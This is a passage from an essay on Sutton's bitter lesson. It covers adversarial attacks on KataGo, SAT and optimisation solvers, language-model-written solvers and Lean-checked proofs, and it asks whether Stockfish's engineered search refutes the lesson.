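KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions with encircling groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with further training it found a variation that worked. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution's focus on neighbouring points caused the weakness.

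The table gives the results for attackers trained against each version, all of which used encircling groups:

| Version attacked | Simulated lines per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-made positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
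| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps but doesn't repair the fault. The 2022 version still lost most of its games when searching ten million lines per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. That result comes from only 50 games, so the true loss rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Search seems to help more once training has partly corrected the network. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 lines per move, but its win rate stalled at 4% when its training continued against 4,096 lines. Longer search still doesn't guarantee a successful defence, since another attacker won the 42% in the table at a much higher setting.

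Switching to a transformer didn't help either. Even the original attacker, which had never played against one, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 lines. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. A program that only plays itself may never reach the positions that would reveal its mistake. Training on attacks protects a program against the particular attacker it has met, and the team suggests that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it against all of them. In the nine-round experiment, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

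Engineered structure has a mixed record here. The passing rule worked completely because a program can check exactly whether territory is safe, and because the rule overrides the network's choice. KataGo's extra inputs offered less protection, since a network can be given a fact and still use it wrongly in unfamiliar positions. In another attack found by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo gives away two stones when the rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from recapturing. KataGo's network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, yet the attacker won 91% of games at 512 lines.

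A reliable rule against encirclement would have to determine whether a given large group can survive, which is the same problem that hand-written evaluation failed to solve. Ordinary matches between engines wouldn't reveal the fault. KataGo's rating measures how well it does against opponents that try to play good Go, and by that measure it is still far stronger than any human.

### Which features of a game favour each design?

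Chess, shogi and Go differ in several ways that matter when choosing a design. The numbers of legal moves are the usual rough averages, and the game-tree sizes come from Shiba and Noda.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per turn | 35 | 80 | 250 |
| Lines of play in a full search | 10^120 | 10^220 | 10^360 |
| Rough score from counting pieces | Good | Fair | Almost useless |
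| Playing out captures | Usually settles the position | Often starts new fights | Rarely settles the position |
| Leading design | Hybrid | No lasting edge | Deep network with tree search |

A hybrid engine does best when a small network can judge most positions fairly well and a fast search can correct its mistakes within a few turns. Chess meets both conditions. In Go, a small network would probably misjudge many groups, and the search would often have to look dozens of turns ahead to find the error, so it makes more sense to use the computation to judge fewer positions more accurately. Shogi has tactics as sharp as chess's but many more moves to consider, which fits its mixed results.

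Three games are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially since each feature ranks the games in the same order. Small Go boards would help to separate their effects. A 9×9 board has at most 81 places for a stone, about as many choices as a shogi position, but groups live and die in the same way as on a 19×19 board. If a hybrid engine matched KataGo on 9×9 but fell far behind on 19×19, the likely obstacle would be the number of moves and the distances across the board. If it fell far behind on both, the more likely obstacle would be judging groups with a small network.

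## Do learned methods replace engineered solvers for logic, optimisation and proof?

In logic and optimisation, neural networks have not replaced engineered solvers, although language models now write or improve some of the best ones. In mathematics, general language models have taken over the search for proofs, while an exact program still checks the results. A program can check the whole answer to most problems in these fields, whereas KataGo's passing rule relied on an exact check of one narrow question.

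### Clause learning

The central problem for logic solvers is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula whose variables can each be true or false, the solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) lists software verification, circuit checking and package installation among the uses of SAT.

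Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true entry. Suppose a package manager has seven packages and these five clauses:

1. not A, or B (A needs B)
2. not P, or Q (P needs Q)
3. not B, or not C, or D (B and C together need D)
4. not C, or not D, or E (C and D together need E)
5. not D, or not E (D and E can't both be installed)

The solver guesses that A is true, and clause 1 forces B. It guesses P, and clause 2 forces Q. Then it guesses C. Clause 3 forces D and clause 4 forces E, which breaks clause 5.

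The solvers of the early 1990s would undo the last guess, make C false and continue. If they later reversed their guess for P, they could try C again and run into the same conflict, even though P and Q had nothing to do with it. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which replaced this approach in the late 1990s, finds the cause of the conflict. Clause 4 forced E because of C and D, and clause 3 forced D because of B and C, so B and C are enough to cause the conflict. The solver adds a sixth clause, "not B, or not C", which rules out 32 of the 128 possible assignments. It then jumps back past P to the point where it had guessed only A. B is already true there, so the new clause makes C false.

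"Learning" here means deduction and involves no statistics. A learned clause applies what the solver found in one part of the search to other parts, as Stockfish's correction history does, but the clause is always correct.

The learned clause is also easy to check. If B and C are both true, following clauses 3 and 4 makes clause 5 fail. A checker needs no information about how the solver found the clause. If a formula has no solution, the solver can list its learned clauses in order, ending in a contradiction, and a small separate program can verify each one. The annual SAT Competition requires such proofs from every solver in its main track, according to its *Output Format*. If the checker runs out of time, the problem counts as unsolved. The organisers' slides, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025), report that checking takes roughly as long as solving.

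The solver's speed depends greatly on which variable it guesses next, when it restarts its search, and which learned clauses it deletes to save memory. These choices don't affect correctness, and people have spent decades tuning the rules for them.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from two periods on a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems each solver solved.

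| Solver | Year | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new one. But the three solvers in each group together solved 124 different problems. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

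As in chess, the split of credit between solvers and hardware depends on which is upgraded first. Replacing the old solvers with the new ones raises the average number of problems solved by 41 on the 1999 computer and by 111 on the 2019 computer, so the newer algorithms were better partly because they could use a faster machine.

Donald Knuth's solvers help to isolate the effect of clause learning, because he wrote them all in the same style without hardware tricks. His backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress didn't help it. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. A preprocessor that simplifies each formula first also helped, taking the backtracking solver from 4 to 45.

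Developers had widely used this set of problems to tune solvers, which probably favours the newer programs. But nobody adapted those programs to the Pentium, which puts them at a disadvantage. On the Pentium, MapleSat, the best solver on the new computer, solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. Progress has also been uneven. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compared the solvers of 2016 to 2020 on one machine and found that the best ones hardly improved until 2018, then made large gains in 2019 and 2020.

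In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT (SAT with three entries per clause) needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how this undermines many theoretical results about which problems are hard. The refutation doesn't make practical solvers faster by itself, because it concerns the worst case as formulas grow, and solvers already do far better than that on formulas with useful structure.

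### Neural networks as solvers

NeuroSAT was the most direct challenge to this engineering. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network that passes messages between variables and clauses. The only training signal for each formula was whether it was satisfiable. After training only on random problems, the network could solve small graph-colouring problems, and it could handle larger formulas than it had trained on if it ran for more rounds. That is the kind of scaling Sutton would look for. But Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroSAT wasn't competitive with the leading solvers.

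*Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later network that proposes values for the variables, measures how well they satisfy the formula and tries again. The network beat an earlier neural solver, and the paper expressed the hope that networks would eventually replace handcrafted heuristics. However, such a network can only show that a formula has a solution, which anyone can check by plugging in the values. Its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

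Networks are more promising as guides for an exact solver, provided that the solver doesn't need guidance too often. A CDCL solver makes guesses much too quickly to run a large model for each one. In cube-and-conquer, a program splits a very hard formula into many easier ones by fixing a few variables, and ordinary solvers then work on those. There are few splits to choose and each one affects a great deal of later work, so a slow model can still save time overall. Kouteili, Typaldos and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, trained a language model with 4 billion weights to choose the splits. The training data came from a Monte Carlo tree search over possible splits, scored by statistics from a solver. This method borrows a good deal from AlphaZero, but still relies on CDCL to solve the easier formulas.

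### Language models that rewrite solvers

Language models have had much more success changing the solver's code. In *AutoSAT* (2024), a model could rewrite only the heuristics in a simple CDCL solver, and people set the rest. In the 2026 journal version, Sun and colleagues report that the resulting solvers beat the classic solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 problem sets and Kissat, a leading modern solver, on 4.

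AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver of this type, won the main track of the SAT Competition in 2025. It is based on a version of Kissat that learns as it runs which of its rules for choosing variables works better. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, used DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to suggest new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. Over many rounds, they mainly changed the function that chooses a rule when the solver restarts.

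A month after the competition, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Nvidia, published *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. It describes SATLUTION, a system that lets language models edit a whole solver, and which started from five 2024 solvers. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote it, then the system ran the new version on the 2024 competition's problems across 800 processor nodes. Like Fishtest, SATLUTION kept changes that tested well, but a model proposed them. After 70 cycles, the team tested the best versions on the 2025 problems, which it had not used to select them.

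| Solver | Solved in the 2025 competition | Solved in Yu and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best version | Not entered | 347 |
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 334 |
| Kissat | 321 | 331 |

Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human-designed champions, but that description is wrong for AE-Kissat-MAB. That solver did improve on Kissat, but Kissat's developers had submitted essentially the 2024 version and worked on their other solver, CaDiCaL, instead (*CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025*, Biere, Faller and colleagues, 2025). AE-Kissat-MAB solved ten more satisfiable problems than Kissat but four fewer unsatisfiable ones.

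SATLUTION also needed people's help. Models that started without human-written rules, or relied only on rules they had made up along the way, did consistently worse. During the run, 11 versions crashed on some problems and 4 failed the correctness tests. The system could discard all of these automatically only because exact checks existed.

Humans had also written the code that the models were editing. In July 2026 the competition gave Armin Biere, Kissat's lead developer, an award for open-source solvers that many of its winners were built on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

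### The 2026 competition

By 2026 the SAT Competition's organisers had put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into separate categories. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks* page, these solvers can win their own awards but not the regular prizes. The regular results therefore no longer show directly whether people or language models produce better solvers.

The main track's winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with a tool that detects symmetries. If ten lorries are identical, any solution has millions of copies that differ only in which lorry does what, and the tool adds clauses that leave the solver fewer of them to consider. The winner solved 276 problems in up to 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by a research group that took part. The group's own parallel system, Mallob, solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301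 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core run had five times as much processor time but solved only one more problem. This is partly due to the overhead of coordinating 800 cores in so short a time, but it also illustrates that more search alone eventually brings little benefit.

Green and colleagues asked a coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to write solvers from scratch, each for only one family of formulas. The 189 families came from more than twenty years of competitions. The agent saw 80% of each family, and the team tested the solvers on the rest. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

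On each family, the specialists competed against whichever of the last four competition winners, including the 2026 winner, did best on the training problems. They beat that opponent on 121 of the 189 families. Across all 189, they improved the competition's usual score, which combines running time with a penalty for unsolved problems, by an average factor of 12, or 5 when the time for checking answers is included. A general solver that the team built from more than a hundred early specialists won what they call the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition.

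Some specialists hardly search at all. In one family of problems, the task is to determine whether a given number of rooks can fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. The formula encodes this as thousands of clauses that don't mention rooks, and a CDCL solver can get stuck searching through them. The specialist recognises the pattern, counts the rooks and the rows, and writes a proof that there are too many rooks. Only 16% of the specialists relied on CDCL alone. According to Green and colleagues, none of this required new algorithms. The agent picked suitable methods from the published literature and implemented them well.

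So these solvers still use engineered structure, but the language model makes it so easy to produce that a solver can have far more of it, for far narrower purposes, than any human team would bother to write. The drawback is that the resulting solvers are fragile. One specialist solver did about 10,000 times worse than the old champions because its test set included a formula with renamed variables, and its training set had none like that.

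The exact checker makes this approach safe. When the team ran specialists on families they weren't written for, most returned no answer. The checking tools rejected the results of seven combinations of specialist and family. Six were false alarms caused by a bug in one of the tools. The seventh was a real error: a solver read very long lines in pieces and lost a minus sign whenever one fell at the end of a piece. A reviewer would probably have missed this among nearly 500,000 lines of generated code. But checking takes time. For one family, the specialist was 917 times better than the old champions before checking and almost four times worse after it, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to verify.

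The same thing is happening to SMT solvers, which combine SAT with other theories such as arithmetic. In March 2026, *LLM2SMT* (2026) described an agent-written solver that handled nearly as many problems as two mature solvers in a single theory. Six months later, Janota and Jakubův (2026), in *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, presented one that beats the 2026 champion at linear arithmetic. The agent's version was weaker than the champion until a 12-hour automatic search found better settings, and on short runs most of the gain came from one family of problems. Agents wrote all the new code, but people chose what to work on next and made the agents follow the literature, which they tended to ignore. The solver's core is still Biere's CaDiCaL and a version of the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s.

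### Branch and bound

Optimisation solvers look for the best answer as well as a valid one. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes and there are four possible loads:

| Load | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 |
| B | 6 | 54 |
| C | 5 | 40 |
| D | 4 | 20 |

The solver first allows loads to be split. The best plan is then all of A and five-sixths of B, worth 95, so no plan that keeps loads whole can be worth more than that. The solver then branches on B, the load it split.

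- Without B, the best plan is A and C, worth 90. Nothing is split, so this is a real plan.
- With B, the limit is 94, using four-fifths of A. This could still beat 90, so the solver branches again, on A. A and B together are too heavy. B without A can reach 86 at most, even with part of C, so the solver drops this branch without deciding about C or D.

The answer is 90, and the bounds prove it. They do the same job as the cutoffs in alpha-beta search.

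A good solver can avoid branching here. A and B can't both fit, so it can add a rule, called a cutting plane, that the shares of A and B add up to at most 1. The answer to the pretend problem is then 90. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) cites a history of the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi in which the version that introduced cutting planes, along with some supporting features, was almost ten times as fast as the one before. Much of the mathematics had been published decades earlier.

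In large problems, the choice of what to branch on can greatly change the size of the search tree. One very good rule, strong branching, tries every candidate and picks the one that tightens the bounds most, but it's slow. In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gasse, Chételat and colleagues trained a network to imitate strong branching, another example of distillation. Inside the academic solver SCIP, the network beat the standard branching rule on several families of problems.

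The network ran on a graphics card, but optimisation solvers mostly run on ordinary processors. In *Hybrid Models for Learning to Branch*, Gupta, Gasse and colleagues (2020) found that the network was no longer competitive without the card. They instead ran the large network once, at the top of the tree, and a tiny one everywhere else. This reduced running time by up to 26% compared with the best methods that needed no graphics card. Nasu had also chosen a small network for shogi because it had to run on an ordinary processor.

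These gains were achieved on families of similar problems, with training for each family. A commercial solver has to handle whatever problems customers send, from airline crew schedules to power grids, and a learned rule that works on one may be useless on another.

### Hardware and algorithms in optimisation

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Better computers made solvers about 20 times faster. Better algorithms made them about another 9 times faster on linear programs, in which all quantities can be fractions, and about 50 times faster on programs with whole-number decisions like the lorry's. The combined speedups were about 180 and 1,000 times. Counted in doublings of speed, algorithms contributed 42% of the first and 57% of the second, both within the range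 that Carlini's figures give for chess.

Koch and colleagues warn that their averages understate the progress in algorithms, because the old solvers can't finish many of today's problems in a reasonable time. Other estimates are far higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that, on 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed, better software doubled the speed of commercial solvers every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a factor of several hundred thousand, while a factor of 50 over two decades means a doubling about every three and a half years. The faster trend starts in the early 1990s, so it includes the arrival of cutting planes. Averages like these also depend heavily on how one treats problems that the old program never finishes. Neural networks had almost no part in the progress that either estimate measures.

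Commercial solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress still use branch and bound. They first simplify the problem, then add cutting planes and use many heuristics to find good solutions early. Some now also run gradient-based methods on graphics cards for very large linear programs. These solvers use machine learning for a few narrow decisions. Xpress, for example, uses a small learned model to choose how to rescale a problem's numbers before solving it (Berthold and Hendel, *Learning to Scale Mixed-Integer Programs*, 2021). Some newer systems use a language model outside the solver to choose its settings for each problem. One is GRIMIP, cited in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026). In all these cases, the learned part affects how long the solver takes, and the bounds still guarantee the answer, up to rounding error.

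### From AlphaGeometry to plain language

Mathematical proof has changed much more. In January 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry resembled a hybrid chess engine. It combined a language model with a hand-written deduction engine, which derived every fact it could from a geometric figure. Many proofs need a point or line that isn't in the figure. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner, which gives two identical halves. When the deduction engine could not find a proof, the language model added a point or line and the engine tried again.

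In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. The full system solved 25. Its language model needed no human proofs because it had trained on 100 million proofs that the deduction engine had helped generate.

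That margin shrank somewhat a few months later, when Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined the deduction engine's techniques with an algebraic method from the 1970s. The combination solved 21 problems on a laptop, without any learning.

In July 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaProof, which handled problems outside geometry. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step against the rules of logic. A network proposed steps, a tree search explored them, and the network trained on the proofs that passed Lean's checks. This is AlphaZero's method with Lean in place of the rules of chess. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems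 into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad within the contestants' time limit, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs, without Lean or a geometry engine. The specialised approach still worked, and the company Harmonic also solved five problems that year with a system built around Lean. But that approach no longer had an advantage in finding proofs, and it needed many more specialised components.

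The disadvantage of leaving Lean out was that people had to read and grade the general models' proofs. That is manageable for six Olympiad problems, because the solutions run to a few pages and the graders already know how to solve the problems.

### Proofs checked in Lean

Checking proofs by hand isn't manageable for the results of 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was finished on 18 October and formalised in Lean the next day. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes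 how Lean's community certified the proof a day after its release, following several independent checks.

Of the engineered parts, general models displaced the specialised searchers, AlphaGeometry's deduction engine and the tree search that AlphaProof ran over steps in Lean, but they still rely on search. *Live Science* reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. These agents are general models that try ideas, read each other's attempts and start again, and nobody designed their search for fluid dynamics. The shift from specialised to general search fits Sutton's essay very well.

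The exact checker is still in use and has become more important. Its job is to verify proofs, not find them, so a better model doesn't make it redundant. If anything, it is more necessary when a model can write millions of lines, because the main alternative is to trust the model. Lean's core also contains very little of the kind of knowledge that Sutton warns about. It has rules for what counts as a valid step, but none for which theorems are interesting or which steps look promising. In that respect it is closer to the rules of chess, which AlphaZero also kept, than to a hand-written evaluation.

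Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone states a theorem slightly wrongly, a correct proof of it may be worthless. This was a small risk for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes up a few lines in Lean's mathematical library and had been there for years before anyone proved it. The risk is larger in software verification, where the statement may be a long description of what a program should do.

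## Does Stockfish's success refute the bitter lesson?

An exact checker such as Lean is easy to reconcile with the bitter lesson, because it plays no part in finding the proof. Stockfish's search rules are harder to reconcile, because people wrote them for chess and they influence every move the engine chooses. Whether they refute Sutton depends on how much his claim covers. The chess record firmly supports him if the claim is about the knowledge that people used to write into evaluation functions, but it has gone against him so far if the claim is about chess-specific design in general.

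### A smaller network and a better search

In July 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, used chess to explain Sutton's essay on his blog, One Useful Thing. He described programs full of human chess wisdom, then Deep Blue, then AlphaZero, and concluded that all the "elegant knowledge of chess was irrelevant". The post also includes two charts of the best human and computer ratings over the years, but Mollick had asked two AI agents to draw them to compare the agents, not to support Sutton's argument.

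In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), Drew Breunig points out that the best engine since 2020 has been Stockfish, which he doesn't consider a general method that exploits computation. He sees Lc0 (Leela) as the true example of the bitter lesson, because it learned chess from the rules alone by playing an enormous number of games. Stockfish had a clever search, but its human-written evaluation of positions held it back. Its developers then adopted Lc0's deep learning techniques and trained a network hundreds of times smaller. Breunig writes that Stockfish "crushed Leela overnight", because its search was more efficient, used the hardware better and saw further ahead. The new version also runs on a phone. He advises readers to remember that computation costs money, and to keep using human-written logic and specialised models where they work.

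The argument that Stockfish refutes the bitter lesson has force because Stockfish wins with less computation, which Sutton says matters most. At TCEC, Lc0 does far more arithmetic per second than Stockfish, so one can't credit Stockfish's wins to arithmetic alone and ignore its design.

Nielsen makes a similar case without relying on Stockfish. He argues that because Sutton's "ultimately" sets no date, Sutton could be right and still give no guidance on whether to bet on human knowledge, computation or a hybrid over the next five to ten years. Hybrids often seem better to him than either pure approach. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that standard deep learning is close to hopeless on some problems, such as simulating quantum fields on a grid, until researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied to Cranmer that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge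 of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

Rezende's remark fits Stockfish well. Nobody has defined exactly when a king is safe, and Stockfish's developers have removed their attempts to do so. But a program can calculate exactly which pieces attack which, and the developers added those attacks to the network's inputs.

Nielsen also objects that Sutton ignores most of what computers do. He writes that nobody builds operating systems by deep learning, and that if this ever becomes routine, it is decades off. This example is less convincing now that language models have written the small operating system in Carlini's chess experiment. However, they wrote it in ordinary code, so a general learning method produced engineered structure rather than replacing it.

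A post on the forum LessWrong, *The ‘Bitter Lesson’ is Wrong*, goes further and argues that researchers abandon useful methods out of "misguided purity" as soon as scaling catches up with them, when they could combine the two and do better still. The post's analogy is quicksort, a sorting method that is very fast on long lists. Practical versions switch to a simpler method for short lists, which makes them faster than pure quicksort even though the simpler method is very slow on long lists.

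Stockfish's developers tried almost exactly this when they kept the hand-written evaluation for lopsided positions. The combination helped, as the post would predict, but so little that they dropped it to simplify the program. They had measured the loss before accepting it, so a desire for purity seems a poor explanation for their decision. The post's other game example, AlphaGo, works against its thesis, because the post credits AlphaGo's success to combining tree search with trained heuristics, and search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends.

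### How well does Breunig's account fit the record?

Breunig exaggerates how weak Stockfish was before it had a neural network. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* dates that change to Season 19. Stockfish had beaten Lc0 in the last TCEC final before it, and the two were about level over their four finals up to then. With a much worse evaluation, Stockfish could not have stayed level with Lc0 if its search "didn't matter", as Breunig puts it.

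In its first final with the neural network, Stockfish scored only one point more against Lc0 than in the previous final.

The design of Stockfish's network came from shogi, but Stockfish owes a lot to Lc0 for the training data it began using in 2021. The story of the "heist" is therefore wrong about what Stockfish borrowed. Its use of Lc0's data makes Stockfish a weaker counterexample to the bitter lesson, because its victories are partly due to large-scale self-play.

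Stockfish's developers did scale up learning, within a limit on how long each evaluation could take, although Breunig also writes that they "utterly rejected scaling laws". Both the network and its training data have grown enormously since the first version. That first network had about 10.5 million weights, between a tenth and a twentieth as many as recent Lc0 networks, so "hundreds of times smaller" describes the computation per position better than the size.

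Breunig's argument still holds only for Stockfish's search, whose rules people wrote. Lc0's network, run at full size, should judge a single position better than the Stockfish network that imitates it. Stockfish still wins, so its search must more than make up the difference.

### Did the human part lose?

A defender of Sutton can accept all this and still deny that Stockfish is a counterexample. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation contained more human chess knowledge than any other part of the engine, and a learned one replaced it. The same thing happened in other engines. *Beyond Stockfish and Leela* (Hartmann, 2025) sorts engines by type of evaluation and type of search. In 2020 the alpha-beta engines with hand-written evaluation included Stockfish's classical version, Komodo and Houdini. By 2025 the leading alpha-beta engines, among them Torch and Komodo's successor Dragon, all used NNUE.

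The remaining part is search, which Sutton names as one of the two methods that scale. On this view, a better search is a way of getting more from computation, so Breunig is wrong to contrast the two. Stockfish also gets stronger with more time or a faster processor, as a scalable method should. People suggested the heuristics inside the search, but testing on Fishtest determined which ones were kept.

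This last argument also applies to the hand-written evaluation, which lost to the network in 2020. According to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the developers tested and tuned that evaluation on Fishtest too. Like the search rules, it had concepts that came from people and numbers that came partly from computation. If selection by Fishtest turns a human design into a product of computation, then the network beat a product of computation, and we can learn little about human knowledge from its victory. If the hand-written evaluation was human knowledge despite the tuning, so are many of the rules in the search. A defender of Sutton can't classify the two differently just because one lost and the other won.

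Alpha-beta search is a general method, so its use in Stockfish is consistent with the bitter lesson. That argument is much weaker for null-move pruning, which has an exception for pawn endings, and for inputs that record which chess pieces attack which. If every human design that survives is counted as general, no result in chess could be evidence against the bitter lesson. Testing the claim requires a definition of built-in knowledge that doesn't depend on which methods won.

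### What Sutton has said about built-in knowledge

Sutton's 2019 essay contains two standards for built-in knowledge. He approves of vision networks that build in certain invariances, but in his closing paragraph he tells researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. An invariance is a kind of symmetry, so the essay doesn't settle whether Stockfish's mirrored board is acceptable. Sutton wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things, and says that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Stockfish's search rules meet half of that condition, because people propose the approximations and Fishtest selects among them.

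In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that starting with human knowledge and then adding scalable methods doesn't have to be bad (Patel, *Richard Sutton*). But he said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", and speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

Of Sutton's statements on the subject, this is the easiest to challenge with Stockfish. Its developers started with an engine full of human knowledge, added a network, and by 2026 had led the pure neural engines for more than five years. They could easily have become locked into the evaluation they had spent years on, but they eventually deleted it. Sutton's "always" is therefore too strong, unless he would exclude Stockfish because what it kept was mostly search.

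Later in the same conversation, Sutton described the bitter lesson more modestly, as an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years. Such an observation can have exceptions, so Stockfish would limit it rather than overturn it. He also remarked that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they drew no power from human knowledge, and that these methods have now "totally won". In top-level chess they have won in evaluation, but Stockfish's search draws heavily on human knowledge.

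In May 2026 Sutton set a much stricter goal. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he wants to design an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world" and learns everything from experience. He imagined its core taking up about five pages of code. Stockfish falls far short of this standard, and Lc0 fails it too, because its developers gave it the rules and designed its transformer around the 64 squares and the relations between them. But Sutton also predicted in the lecture that future textbooks will accept building in some good domain knowledge, as long as the agent can keep developing its own concepts while it runs. Neither engine does much of this, since their networks don't change during a game. Stockfish's correction history comes a little closer, although it uses a rule that people wrote.

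A later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, contains the clearest definition. Sutton said that people need "fancy algorithms", provided that these scale with computation rather than with human input. He repeated that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should complement learning, although in practice the two have been in conflict. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. Learning from the internet let them use vast amounts of computation, but he expects the limits of that human text to hold them back.

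By this definition, a complicated search rule is acceptable if it still helps when the engine has more time. Late-move reductions seem to qualify, because they save more work in deeper searches. Stockfish's threat inputs may also qualify, since their measured gain rose with thinking time, although those tests were far from conclusive. But threat inputs are plainly chess knowledge. If they count as scalable, then a method can scale without being general, and Sutton's claim requires both. It is close to a tautology that scalable methods will win once there is more computation. Sutton's more interesting claim is that domain knowledge usually fails to scale.

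Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, suggested a more practical test in the same interview. He argued that synthetic training data depends on human experts, and asked who would generate it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. If Stockfish's contributors stopped work, SPSA could keep tuning the existing numbers for a while, but Fishtest would soon run out of new ideas to test. Lc0 could continue to play itself and train, but without people it would have missed the gain of more than 100 Elo from switching to transformers. By this test, both engines depend on human designers, but Stockfish depends on them more.

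The test also has a different result if the engineers are themselves programs. Patel asked Sutton whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense once there are millions of AI researchers whose number grows with the available computation. Sutton doubted it. He said AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge, and he saw no reason to bring in expertise from other agents. The specialised SAT solvers that a coding agent wrote in 2026 are some evidence for Patel's side. They contain a lot of domain knowledge, though no human expert had to write them, and they beat the best general solver on most families of problems.

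### Three readings of the lesson

People who argue about Stockfish often have different claims in mind. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs. Stockfish refutes the hard reading, because a larger network would make the engine weaker if the extra accuracy didn't make up for the lost speed. But Sutton's call for fancy algorithms shows that he doesn't hold that view. For chess, it helps to divide the soft reading into three claims.

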